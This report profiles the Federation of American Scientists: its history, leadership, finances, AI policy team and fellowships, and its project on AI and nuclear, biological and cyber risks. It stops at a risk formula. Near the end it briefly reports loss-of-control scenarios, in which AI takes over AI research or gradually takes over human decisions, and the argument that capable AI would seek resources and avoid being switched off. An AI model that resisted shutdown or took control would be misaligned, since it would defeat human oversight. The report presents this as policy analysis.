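# The Federation of American Scientists: its leadership and its work on AI governance

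## What is the Federation of American Scientists, and who has led it?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a non-profit policy organisation in Washington, D.C. that tries to bring scientific and technical expertise into government decisions. Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. For most of its history FAS was known for its work on nuclear weapons, arms control and official secrecy. Under Daniel Correa, who has led it since 2021, it also works on climate, wildfire, public data, the workings of federal agencies and artificial intelligence (AI).

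### From the atomic bomb to arms control

The founders included staff from Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and Oak Ridge, which produced enriched uranium. They organised on 30 November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists and first campaigned against the May-Johnson bill in Congress, which would have left the US military with most of the control over atomic research and weapons. The scientists set up in Washington, wrote to members of both houses and worked with sympathetic congressmen on an alternative. That became the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. They also argued that no defence against the bomb was feasible in the near future and that safety therefore depended on international control.

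The Federation of Atomic Scientists became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) on 6 January 1946. FAS says the new name recognized the hundreds of scientists from other disciplines who had joined. By 1948 it had 2,500 members in twenty local associations. Its founders warned about nuclear weapons and campaigned for the creation of the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that now funds much of the country's basic research. In the *2025 annual report*, Correa treats both efforts as precedents for what FAS does today.

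The movement had shrunk by 1969, when FAS had a budget of roughly $7,000 a year and relied mostly on volunteers. Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who had written two books on arms control, took over in June 1970 and led FAS for thirty years, the first five as its only staff member. Stone had argued against anti-ballistic missile systems since 1963, and he made FAS a persistent critic of Pentagon spending, which put him on President Nixon's list of political enemies in 1973. He also pressed American scientists to defend Soviet colleagues, especially the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and helped open scientific exchange with China in 1972.

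From the mid-1980s, FAS relied less on famous scientists and more on professional analysts and journalists. Two long-running projects came to define it. Steven Aftergood directed the Project on Government Secrecy from 1991 to 2021, publishing government documents that were hard to find or had never been released. Hans Kristensen runs the Nuclear Information Project, which uses open sources to estimate the size of the world's nuclear arsenals and publishes the estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Both projects used very few people to supply facts that governments preferred to keep secret.

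### The presidents between Stone and Correa

Henry Kelly succeeded Stone in 2000 and served for about eight years. He had been a senior scientist at the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress, and a science adviser in the Clinton White House. Kelly put more weight on using science to benefit the public in the United States. Alongside its security work, FAS built learning software, including *Immune Attack*, a game in which school students pilot a tiny drone through the bloodstream. In 2004 the MacArthur Foundation gave FAS $2.4 million, the foundation's largest grant to it.

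That one grant was bigger than FAS's total income in most years under Charles Ferguson, president from 2010 to 2017. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists* show annual revenue between $1.1 million and $2.5 million for the years ending June 2011 to June 2017. Ten directors left the board in September 2015, among them the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the political scientist Scott Sagan. Six remained, including the chair, Gilman Louie, and the technology investor Peter Thiel.

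Ali Nouri came next. He probably started around the middle of 2018, since he received $84,135 for that calendar year and $148,750 for 2019. While he was president, in 2019, FAS hired Correa to launch the Day One Project, which helps outside experts write policy proposals that the government could act on. Nouri left in January 2021 to join the Biden administration. LittleSis, in *Leadership & Staff*, lists him as Biden's nominee for assistant secretary of energy for congressional and intergovernmental affairs.

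### Daniel Correa

Correa, who is not a scientist, holds a law degree and a master's degree in economics from Yale. He has spent his career on innovation policy, the rules and money that governments use to encourage research and new industries. He was the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He then spent four years in the Obama administration, in charge of innovation policy as an assistant director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Daniel Correa*, he developed the administration's innovation strategy and led initiatives that invested hundreds of millions of dollars in research commercialisation, entrepreneurship and government technology.

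After leaving the White House, he set up the Federal Innovation Council, a forum for senior officials, at the non-profit Partnership for Public Service in 2017. At Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, he led a project that recruited technical experts to write policy proposals. The Day One Project at FAS took up the same idea on a larger scale.

Correa became acting president in January 2021 and chief executive later that year. The Federation of American Scientists' announcement, *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*, defined the job as covering the organisation's vision and all of its management, including budget and communications. In it, Correa listed biological and public health threats, the scientific workforce and climate change as problems he wanted FAS to take on, but did not list AI. His official profile describes a broader ambition to widen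 FAS's portfolio "to encompass all of science policymaking" while building on its record in nuclear transparency.

FAS lists a dozen pieces by Correa from 2021 to 2026. None has AI in its title, and several are about how the government funds research. One proposes that the National Science Foundation test awarding some grants by lottery. Others promote focused research organisations, which are independent labs that build tools or data for a whole field. Two former FAS fellows, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, advocated such labs in a 2020 policy memo. By December 2025 the National Science Foundation was planning to fund labs of this type, and Correa interviewed the two about it. When he writes about impact, he has in mind results like this, where an agency takes up an outside expert's proposal years later.

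*Dan Correa*, a profile on the Institute for Progress website, lists him as a board member of that institute, another Washington think tank concerned with innovation. The two organisations also share published work, as the lottery proposal appears on both their websites. According to the same profile, Correa was deputy director of the get-out-the-vote effort in Florida for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. FAS describes itself as nonpartisan, and that is its legal and working position, but its chief executive's time in government and politics was on the Democratic side.

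Correa's public statements on AI are brief. In his December 2025 letter, he listed work on "the implications of AI advances on biorisks and nuclear weapons" among the year's achievements, along with work on wildfire and extreme heat. This focus on how AI changes older dangers fits FAS's history. He devoted far more of the letter to the state of American science. He wrote that federal funding and priorities had shifted on a "seismic" scale that year, and that scientists could not simply hope for a return to the status quo. He wanted them to accept reform of their own institutions and to keep research from becoming a partisan cause.

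FAS as an organisation has been more direct. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) concluded an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In its press release, FAS described AI as "rapidly changing global risks" and called technical expertise essential to successful policymaking. Correa has given such work a place at FAS and found partners for it, while specialists on his staff and outside authors make the detailed arguments about AI.

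### Who holds authority now

Jedidah Isler, an astrophysicist, holds the most senior scientific post under Correa. FAS appointed her as its first chief science officer in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) asked her to bring scientific expertise and strategic direction to the policy teams. Isler studied supermassive black holes at Yale and as a faculty member at Dartmouth College, then moved to the White House science office, where her work included research security, open science and AI.

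Isler also represents FAS before Congress. On 30 June 2026 she testified to a House subcommittee that was considering bills on American technological leadership. She argued that commissions, procurement restrictions and security reviews help only if Congress also protects the research and workforce that new technology depends on. She also urged members to guard against political interference in science. Competition with China prompted the hearing, and Isler accepted that China was the main competitor, but she emphasized American research budgets and the government's capacity to carry out its own plans.

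The board of directors oversees both of them and provides FAS with strategic advice and accountability. Its leadership is changing. Louie has chaired it since 2009, through all of Ferguson's and Nouri's presidencies. He was a video game entrepreneur, then a venture capitalist, and now heads the investment organisation America's Frontier Fund. In 2018 he joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, and in 2022 he joined the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. He was therefore directly involved in federal AI policy well before FAS had much of an AI programme.

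On 30 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists announced that Louie would step down at the end of the year and become chair emeritus, an advisory role. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, will become interim chair in January 2027, and one of his first tasks will be to find more board members. Garg joined the board in September 2025 and, like Correa and Isler, once worked in the White House science office.

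Matt Lira, who joined the board in January 2026, adds political balance. He advised the Republican House leaders Eric Cantor and Kevin McCarthy and worked in the White House Office of American Innovation during Donald Trump's first term. When the Federation of American Scientists (2026) introduced the two men together that March, it highlighted Lira's support from both parties. FAS needs people both parties will listen to, because Republicans hold the White House and Democrats are about to take over Congress.

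### Money and staff

FAS was a very small organisation until the Day One Project began. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from tax returns that ProPublica compiled. Each year ends in June.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Salaries and wages, excluding executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
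| 2022 | 28.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 10.1 |

Revenue fluctuates because a foundation may promise several years of money at once, and charities usually record such a gift when the donor commits to it. Expenses are a better guide to the organization's growth. They rose every year and were 22 times as high in 2024 as in 2018. The growth started under Nouri, in the first full year of the Day One Project, but most of it came under Correa. The leader's pay also rose. Nouri's salary never reached $170,000, while Correa received $529,209 according to the 2024 return.

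Nearly all of FAS's money is philanthropic. Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, a profile drawn from tax filings, counts $53.7 million from 56 funders between 2020 and 2024. The Walton Family Foundation gave about a third of that, $18.4 million, and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave $4.8 million. FAS also receives substantial federal grants, though they have little to do with AI. According to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843*, FAS spent $7.19 million of federal money in the year to June 2025, $7.05 million of it from a programme for regional food business centres.

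These totals overstate the size of FAS's own policy staff. Salaries, including those of executives, made up only about 40 per cent of spending in 2024. FAS also makes grants and acts as a fiscal sponsor, which lets young outside projects raise charitable money through it. Part of the payroll goes to fellows, including scientists whom FAS helps enter temporary government service. FAS had 36 employees in June 2022, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes tax data. FAS's wage bill tripled over the next two years, so it probably had many more employees by mid-2024.

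FAS's administration had trouble keeping up with its growth. It hired its first chief financial officer and first chief growth officer during what *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team* called "a period of rapid growth", but the independent audit for the year to June 2024 identified a material weakness in internal controls, a flaw serious enough to limit how reliably an organisation can report its finances. The audit of federal grants for the following year recorded no findings.

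The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) voluntarily recognised its staff's union in 2024. In July 2026 it announced its first collective bargaining agreement, with District 4 of the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM). The two-year contract covers 25 people, some of whom work on AI policy and nuclear monitoring. It sets up a grievance procedure, requires just cause for discipline, forbids using surveillance to track productivity, and guarantees two weeks' notice of layoffs or equivalent pay.

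IAM also reported that FAS had faced "significant financial and organizational challenges" throughout the talks, which began in January 2025. In March 2026, Correa spoke of "unprecedented growth in the past few years". These accounts can both be true, because the growth in the tax returns runs to June 2024 and the talks coincided with the upheaval in federal funding that Correa described in his letter.

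## Who runs FAS's AI policy work, and how does it turn ideas into policy?

FAS has a small AI policy team and relies on outside experts for many of its proposals. It finds those experts through the Day One Project, edits what they write and helps them reach officials. The team lost its associate director in the first half of 2026, and it is unclear whether FAS has hired the more senior director it then advertised for.

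### The team and its vacancies

Oliver Stephenson was FAS's associate director for AI and emerging technology policy. He holds a doctorate in geophysics from Caltech, where he applied deep learning to disaster response, and he advised on science and technology policy on Capitol Hill before joining FAS. His FAS staff profile, *Oliver Stephenson*, listed him as a former employee by 18 June 2026. Between February and June, his last months of publications, he put his name to a proposal for a national AI laboratory, a long study of face recognition errors, a report on AI and global security, and an agenda for fairness in AI.

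Clara Langevin and Caroline Siegel Singh were still writing on AI for FAS in autumn 2026. Langevin is an AI policy specialist who, according to FAS, previously headed the AI platform at a World Economic Forum affiliate in Brazil, where she led projects on how governments buy AI. Siegel Singh manages the AI and emerging technology portfolio. Her FAS profile, *Caroline Siegel Singh*, lists political appointments under California Governor Gavin Newsom and at the Federal Trade Commission. Kate Garman Burns, who directs FAS's work with states and cities, also covers AI, according to FAS's *Meet our staff* page in December 2026.

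Other authors range from outside lawyers to interns. Siegel Singh wrote *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) with Nicholas Garcia, whom Tech Policy Press' *Nick Garcia* lists as senior policy counsel at Public Knowledge, another non-profit. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, whom FAS describes as an AI policy intern and an undergraduate, was the sole author of *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo on the executive order that set up voluntary government access to frontier AI models before release (EO 14409). Readers may want to check the byline before treating an AI proposal on FAS's website as the organisation's considered view.

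FAS has spent most of 2026 trying to hire AI policy staff. In December 2025 it advertised for someone to lead its safety work, in *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy* (2025). By June 2026 it also wanted a director for the whole AI portfolio, at $175,000 to $215,000 a year. *Director, AI Policy* listed a "multi-million dollar budget" and two more mid-level staff. One listing for the post gave a deadline of 11 July, and another gave 24 July. In August FAS was still advertising a one-year job at $75,000 to $90,000, in *Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*. As of 27 November, the recent press releases in FAS's *Media Center* did not announce an appointment to any of these posts.

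The shortage seems to have been worst in AI safety. In its advertisement for a director, FAS described its existing team as experts in AI fairness and transparency and in state and local AI governance. It wanted the new manager to focus on safety research, help for policymakers and a fellowship for outside experts. When FAS launched its second AI safety fellowship, it was still looking for the person who would help run it.

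The director's job description is also the clearest account of what FAS wants its AI work to be. The portfolio covers three areas: safety and security; fair and trustworthy AI; and uses of AI that serve the public, such as science, energy and government services. FAS acknowledges that people often discuss these separately, and it wants a director who takes "potential catastrophic risk seriously" without making fairness, responsible adoption or public benefit an afterthought.

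The formal requirements, however, give more weight to AI safety and security. Every candidate must be fluent in that field, including catastrophic risk, tests for dangerous capabilities and the misuse of AI in cyber, biological and nuclear attacks. Candidates need deeper expertise in only one area, which may also be safety. An expert in catastrophic risk could therefore qualify with little background in discrimination or civil rights, but a civil rights expert would still need to understand frontier models.

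### The Day One Project

Joshua Schoop, deputy director of the Day One Project since it started in 2019, took over from Correa, who had become FAS's chief executive. In *FAS Welcomes Expanded Leadership in Science, Technology, Education, & Talent*, Correa said of Schoop's work on the project that he was the person "most responsible for so much of its impact". FAS announced at the same time that Erica Goldman was joining as director of science policy. She came from the Global Council for Science and the Environment, where she had worked on getting research into environmental decisions. By March 2026 Goldman was director of Day One and policy entrepreneurship, according to FAS's staff list.

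FAS calls its method policy entrepreneurship. Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025), in *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, define it as giving experts the tools, guidance and contacts to shape policies and to "work directly with policymakers". Wilson (2024) explains the need for it in *Policy Entrepreneurship to Address Today's Biggest Challenges*, arguing that many policymakers want to change things but lack the capacity, the expertise and often the staff. A proposal to these officials therefore has to offer a good idea and explain who would carry it out and how.

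One example is *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs*, an AI memo published in June 2025. It proposes a benchmarking hub because the Department of Defense has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for the AI models it buys. The memo names two defence offices that should lead the hub, the Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer and the Defense Innovation Unit. It also identifies an existing purchasing platform, Tradewinds, through which the department could start using the benchmarks.

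FAS trains outsiders to write policy papers and brief officials, which staff do at a conventional think tank. This lets a small team cover subjects that it could never hire staff for. It also makes the proposals less coherent as a whole, because each author argues for one measure and nobody has to decide which measure matters most or whether they fit together.

### How a policy sprint works

FAS often gathers proposals through policy sprints, which are time-limited calls on a single theme. It ran one on AI legislation in 2024 and published 15 memos to Congress, according to *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (2024), a page about one of the memos. They covered health care, education, research, privacy and AI safety. One proposal was an early warning system for threats to national security and public safety. A later sprint dealt with AI and energy.

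The largest recent sprint on AI concerned fairness. FAS ran it with the Kapor Foundation as part of a two-year initiative. Its call for applications, *Policy Sprint*, closed on 20 November 2025. Applicants had to start with a specific harm and evidence of it. They then had to say which official or agency could act, why that level of government was appropriate, what laws or programmes already existed and what should change. FAS also asked them to disclose any use of general-purpose AI in drafting. An advisory group of technologists and civil society leaders guided the project. FAS offered editing and publicity, and paid $2,000 for each finished memo.

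The Federation of American Scientists' *Source Code* (2026) collects ten memos published between 8 and 11 June 2026, almost seven months after the deadline. One proposes a way to verify AI decisions in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Others deal with police reports drafted by AI, software that sets workers' pay and schedules, and agreements between data centre developers and nearby communities.

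Several of the memos are for state governments, including one on how states should buy AI and one on making rural communities visible in AI systems in Kansas. States are a sensible audience because they run schools, police forces and much of Medicaid, and can set conditions on what they buy without waiting for Congress. FAS has also started its first sprint for a single state, Colorado.

The Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE*, the staff essay that accompanies the memos, argues that policymakers must look beyond better software and ask whether a particular use of AI is legitimate at all, who benefits from it and who bears the risks. A face recognition system could be equally accurate for everyone and still be wrong for a city to use. In *Americans Would Trust AI More if Policies Ensuring Fairness Were Implemented*, Langevin, Siegel Singh and colleagues (2026) connect these questions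 to public distrust of AI, which they consider especially worrying because AI already affects access to health care, housing and jobs.

Work on a memo's proposals is supposed to continue after publication. FAS says it has briefed congressional staff on its proposals for Congress and held private meetings on AI risks with administration officials and members of Congress. A $2,000 fee is unlikely to pay for months of advocacy, but FAS has a fellowship for authors who want to keep promoting an idea.

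### The AI safety fellowship

The Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship gives people part-time support to take one idea to decision-makers. Early fellows worked on subjects such as environmental justice and health equity. From January to June 2025, FAS and the Aspen Institute, a non-profit known for convening leaders, ran the first cohort devoted to AI safety. Its six fellows were Maria Dooling, Kateryna Halstead, Jam Kraprayoon, Christopher Maximos, Joe O'Brien and Matteo Pistillo.

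Their work produced six memos, including the one on defence benchmarks. Another called for a way to assess the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control systems. A third proposed a national centre on the reliability and security of advanced AI, and a fourth proposed grants to help state and local governments deal with AI threats. The last two concerned research, one on interpretability (how AI models work internally) and the other on assurance and security, meaning ways to check that a model is safe and to protect it from attack.

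FAS published the memos on 10 and 11 June, before the White House released its AI Action Plan in late July. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a summary by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the memo on assurance called for the White House science office and the National Science Foundation to write research priorities for assurance and security into the plan. The plan did include research on interpretability, control and robustness, as well as support for AI evaluation.

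The memos probably did not cause this. Six weeks is very little time to change a government-wide plan, and FAS had already recommended work on interpretability in its public comments that March. The fellows may have spoken to officials before they published, since the fellowship offered introductions, but FAS has not described any such conversation. FAS claims in the manager advertisement that its AI safety proposals "have shaped government policy" but gives no example.

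The second AI safety cohort began on 30 September 2026 and runs until 28 February 2027. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, fellows commit an average of five hours a week and receive $5,000, or roughly $50 an hour. They can receive another $1,000 for the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan. They attend training and reading groups, and meet as a group twice a month and with a staff mentor once a month. FAS scheduled a retreat in California for November and a final event in Washington for late February, where the fellows will present their memos to policymakers.

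More than 3,700 people applied for the fellowship, Langevin wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). FAS had said that the programme would particularly suit people with little direct experience of public policy, but at least one fellow has plenty. J.B. Branch already leads advocacy on AI accountability at the consumer group Public Citizen, according to FAS. The cohort's topics include biosecurity, the workforce needed to keep AI systems safe, and how the government evaluates frontier models.

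### Focused research organizations

The best case for FAS's influence on the Action Plan is the focused research organization, an idea that has little to do with AI safety. In 2020, FAS published a memo in which Marblestone and Rodriques advocated this type of independent lab, whose work is not immediately profitable. FAS followed it with experts' proposals for particular labs. Philanthropists then put more than $100 million into such organizations, and the Action Plan endorsed them in July 2025.

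The Federation of American Scientists said in its response that month, *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, that it believed this was the first time the US government had explicitly embraced the model. The evidence for a connection is fairly strong because the idea has a distinctive name and a traceable history. Officials who used the term in 2025 very probably got it, directly or indirectly, from the people who had been promoting it since 2020, and FAS was one of those people's earliest publishers.

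It is harder to say how much credit FAS deserves. By 2025 officials could look at working labs as well as a memo, and the labs may have been more persuasive. The donors and the two scientists could also have made the case without FAS. The example shows that an idea may need five years (a long time in AI policy) and substantial private funding before a government takes it up.

FAS's other claims about the plan are weaker. It wrote that proposals for scientific datasets and for using AI to discover materials "echo" those of the Day One Project, and that a planned toolbox to help agencies buy AI "closely mirrors" its own recommendation. These resemblances may have other sources, since the White House had invited public comments and plenty of people could have suggested better datasets or clearer purchasing advice. To show influence, FAS would need more specific evidence, such as an official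 who credits a memo, wording that passed from a memo into the plan, or a draft that changed after a meeting.

### Who pays for the AI work

Foundations and other non-profits pay for much of FAS's AI policy work. The Kapor Foundation supported the fairness sprint, and the Future of Life Institute funded the project on AI and global risk. FAS does not name a funder in its advertisement for the second AI safety fellowship.

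Outside programmes have also supplied staff. Jack Titus, a former high school teacher with degrees in philosophy and economics, worked on AI policy at FAS as a member of the Horizon Fellowship's second cohort, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jack Titus*. Horizon selects and trains fellows, then helps them find a host among federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and funds them there for one or two years. The host gets a full-time AI specialist funded from elsewhere, but it can choose only from people Horizon has selected.

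FAS's dependence on grants affects who does the work and for how long. It offered the safety manager a one-year term, with any extension subject to funding, and said in the director advertisement that further hiring would also depend on funding. The new director will have to help raise that money. FAS wants someone who has won support from donors interested in AI safety, global catastrophic risks, fairness or innovation. These donors have different priorities, so a broad portfolio gives the director more potential funders to approach.

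## What did FAS conclude about AI and nuclear, biological and cyber risks?

In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave FAS $1.5 million to study how AI changes older global dangers. FAS finished the study, called the AI x Global Risk Nexus Project, in May 2026. FAS concluded that AI has so far worsened existing dangers more than it has created new ones, and that the US government cannot yet measure how much worse they are as a result. It recommended several overlapping layers of protection, because any single layer may fail.

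### The project and the people who ran it

FAS started the project because specialists were working separately. Nuclear experts studied command systems, biosecurity experts studied pathogens, and AI researchers argued about how fast the technology would improve. FAS held six roundtables, according to the project's final report, *Converging Risks* (2026). They covered nuclear command, biology, cyber operations, military uses of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI as capable as people at mental work) and the links between these fields. FAS also gave six briefings to policymakers.

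More than 300 people attended the workshops. Those who agreed to be named come mostly from think tanks and universities. They include James Acton, who co-directs nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. FAS says people from frontier AI companies also took part, but none appears on the public list.

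Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms control official in the Obama White House, directed FAS's Global Risk programme and led the project at first. The January 2026 memo on biology still listed him as director. By March, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed Yong-Bee Lim, the programme's associate director, as project leader, and by May it described Wolfsthal as the former director. Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, was senior adviser. Oliver Stephenson supplied much of the AI expertise.

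FAS's Nuclear Information Project also helped. FAS thanks the project's whole team in the final report, and thanks Matt Korda and Eliana Johns by name in a March 2026 memo on AI and nuclear risks. FAS's page *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists five memos, but not that one.

The funder, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral, because it campaigns on AI risk. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, and its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, wrote background papers for the workshops. FAS states that the views in the final report belong to its authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the funder or participants.

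The recommendations support that to some extent. FAS did not call for a pause, and it wrote that dealing with these risks "does not require halting innovation". The funder probably influenced the choice of subject more than the recommendations, since a project about AI and catastrophe was unlikely to spend much time on the possibility that AI is overrated.

### Nuclear command and control

The United States controls more than 3,700 nuclear weapons through a network of sensors, communications links, planning tools and procedures. The network must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can use them without such an order. On 27 February 2025, 30 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and foundations spent a day in Washington discussing where AI belongs in this network. FAS published the results that summer in *Artificial Intelligence,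 and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

The nuclear command network already uses AI. Older, rule-based software combines data from several command centres for early warning, and the military has used narrow AI tools for years to process intelligence signals. It is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, the type behind chatbots, for nuclear command.

Participants saw little danger in using AI for maintenance and logistics, where success is easy to measure and a person has time to check the result. They worried most about war planning, targeting and advice to leaders in a crisis. An AI system that predicts how an adversary will behave in a nuclear crisis has almost no real cases to learn from, and a president may have no time to question its answer.

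The main attraction of AI is that processing warnings faster should give leaders longer to think. Several participants feared the reverse, because quick analysis may encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict on both sides. They also pointed out that governments can gain time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine, and that some of these may be safer.

Nobody at the workshop knew of any US guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command. The meeting was unclassified, so classified guidance may exist. If none exists, the government could approve new uses one at a time without a common test of what is too dangerous.

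FAS made five recommendations:

- Write guidelines and metrics for judging proposed uses of AI.
- Turn the principle of human control into technical requirements and training, and keep AI away from launch authority.
- Compare every AI proposal with simpler upgrades or changes in doctrine before adopting it.
- Open talks with other nuclear powers, starting with shared terms and confidence-building measures.
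- Maintain the skills of the people who run the system.

The comparison with simpler options is the most useful of these, because it requires anyone who wants to add AI to show that nothing safer would do the job. The timing is also good. Much of the US system is too old to run modern AI, and the government is at an early stage of replacing it, so it can set limits before it buys the equipment. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a separate FAS report, also covers AI in this modernisation.

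The advice to keep a "human in the loop" is the weak point. Participants at the same workshop discussed research showing that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. In its final report, FAS accepted that a person can be in the loop and still approve whatever the software recommends. It now wants agencies to check whether operators have the time, information, authority and training to overrule the software.

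### Is human error the greater danger?

A sceptic could reply that no government will ever let AI launch nuclear weapons, and that the real danger is leaders who misjudge each other. The first claim has good support. Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Workshop participants with government experience said that the people in charge of nuclear command do not take risks with it. A few analysts disagree with official policy and want more automation. FAS cites Lowther and McGiffen's 2024 article "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever".

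FAS largely accepts the second claim, since its main worry is that AI will cause people to misjudge. Before it funded the project, the Future of Life Institute (2023) had similarly argued that if an AI system reported an enemy launch, people would be unlikely to contradict it, whether or not it was right. But when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. His decision shows that people can contradict a machine, but a country would be unwise to count on every officer to do so.

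A government that promises to keep humans in charge of launch decisions also has to convince its rivals that it is doing so. Rivals cannot inspect each other's software, and participants feared that states would assume the worst, for instance that a rival had connected its warning systems directly to its missiles. A government could therefore leave every launch decision to humans and still frighten another into acting first.

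The remaining disagreement is about priorities. If misjudgement is the main problem, hotlines, smaller arsenals and longer warning times would help with or without AI, and they may deserve more effort than rules for software. FAS has no data that could settle this. It concedes in its final report that there are few, if any, real cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis.

### Biological risks

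On 12 June 2025, more than 50 experts met in Washington with staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan to discuss AI and biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) groups their views into three findings.

AI may increase biological risk in two ways. Chatbots can give more people access to biological knowledge and help them with problems, while specialised design tools can extend what trained scientists can do. These risks call for different policies, because safeguards on a public chatbot will not stop an expert with a specialised tool, and close supervision of laboratories will miss an amateur working outside them.

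The second finding is that evidence arrives too late. One participant noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Chaudhry's background paper described a 2023–24 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which experts saw no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot. OpenAI tested GPT-4 and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit. Both results are poor guides to the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

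Better tests would still leave some uncertainty. Biology depends on hands-on skill, materials and equipment, so a model that answers questions well may not help anyone do the work. FAS warned against treating impressive answers as proof of real-world ability, and against assuming that today's practical obstacles will last.

The third finding is more hopeful because participants thought governments could reduce the risk now, without waiting to learn exactly how much AI helps an attacker. They wanted limits on what models will do, checks by companies that supply biological materials, and systems to detect and respond to an outbreak. Detection has a mixed record. BioWatch, a US programme meant to warn cities early of a biological attack, raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes and lost people's trust.

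FAS then listed five policy options:

- The government could create a fast, continuing programme to test how much AI helps with biological tasks.
- Congress could fund longer-term research on the same question, including cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies.
- The government could strengthen DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the order.
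- AI developers could restrict the riskiest biological capabilities to approved users and monitor their use.
- The executive branch could bring together responsibilities that it now divides among many agencies.

Screening has the strongest case because it works the same way whether the knowledge behind a dangerous order came from a chatbot, a textbook or an expert's memory. It also already had some official backing through a 2024 White House framework and purchasing requirements from the National Institutes of Health. But companies that screen orders in one country cannot stop less careful companies elsewhere from filling them.

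FAS presented these as options for discussion and said that including them did not mean that any participant endorsed them. In the nuclear memo, however, FAS itself recommended actions.

### Cyber, military and general AI risks

FAS published its memo on military integration in December 2025 and its memos on cyber risk and AGI in January 2026. It drew on all three discussions for *Converging Risks*.

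On cyber risk, FAS concluded that AI has reduced the skill and money needed for sophisticated attacks. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses, so much depends on whether attackers or defenders get them first. The worst case is a coordinated attack on power, finance or hospitals in which the government cannot tell who is responsible. It would then have to either risk retaliating against the wrong country or appear to do nothing.

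In its military work, FAS was less concerned about fully autonomous weapons than about a gradual loss of control and understanding as armed forces compete to adopt AI. Some organisations measure success by how many AI systems they deploy or how quickly they do so. FAS warned that such targets reward deploying a system before anyone knows how it behaves under stress or deception.

AGI divided participants more than any other subject. FAS describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the fast version, AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a stronger one. In the slow version, governments and companies gradually hand over decisions to AI until people have little influence left. In May 2026, FAS judged that current systems did not appear to have all the abilities needed for a loss of control, but that experts disagreed enough to justify planning for it.

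### Three views of AI

Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about what AI is, which *Converging Risks* sorts into three groups. In the "mirage" view, AI is an overhyped product with lasting limits, comparable to cryptocurrency, and its dangers are fraud, wasted investment and officials who buy systems that do not work.

In the "normal technology" view, which FAS takes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, AI is like electricity. It may change a great deal, but over decades, as institutions reorganise around it. People remain in charge, and the main risks are misuse, excessive trust and careless adoption.

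In the "autonomous power" view, AI may soon exceed human abilities and start to act on goals of its own. Supporters cite rapid progress in software engineering and argue that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Critics answer that the experiments showing such behaviour often use artificial set-ups that encourage it.

The Federation of American Scientists relies mainly on the second and third views, where it sees the largest global risks, but does not endorse one view over the others. It suggests that officials ask of any AI proposal who or what it treats as the actor, what evidence it relies on, which risk it addresses, what evidence would count for or against that risk, and whether that evidence will come in time. These questions are useful for a congressional office that hears from all three camps. FAS also found that people in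 every camp could support better testing, more openness from developers and more technical staff in government.

### The risk formula

FAS organises its analysis around a formula that US security agencies often use, which it shortens to TVC:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

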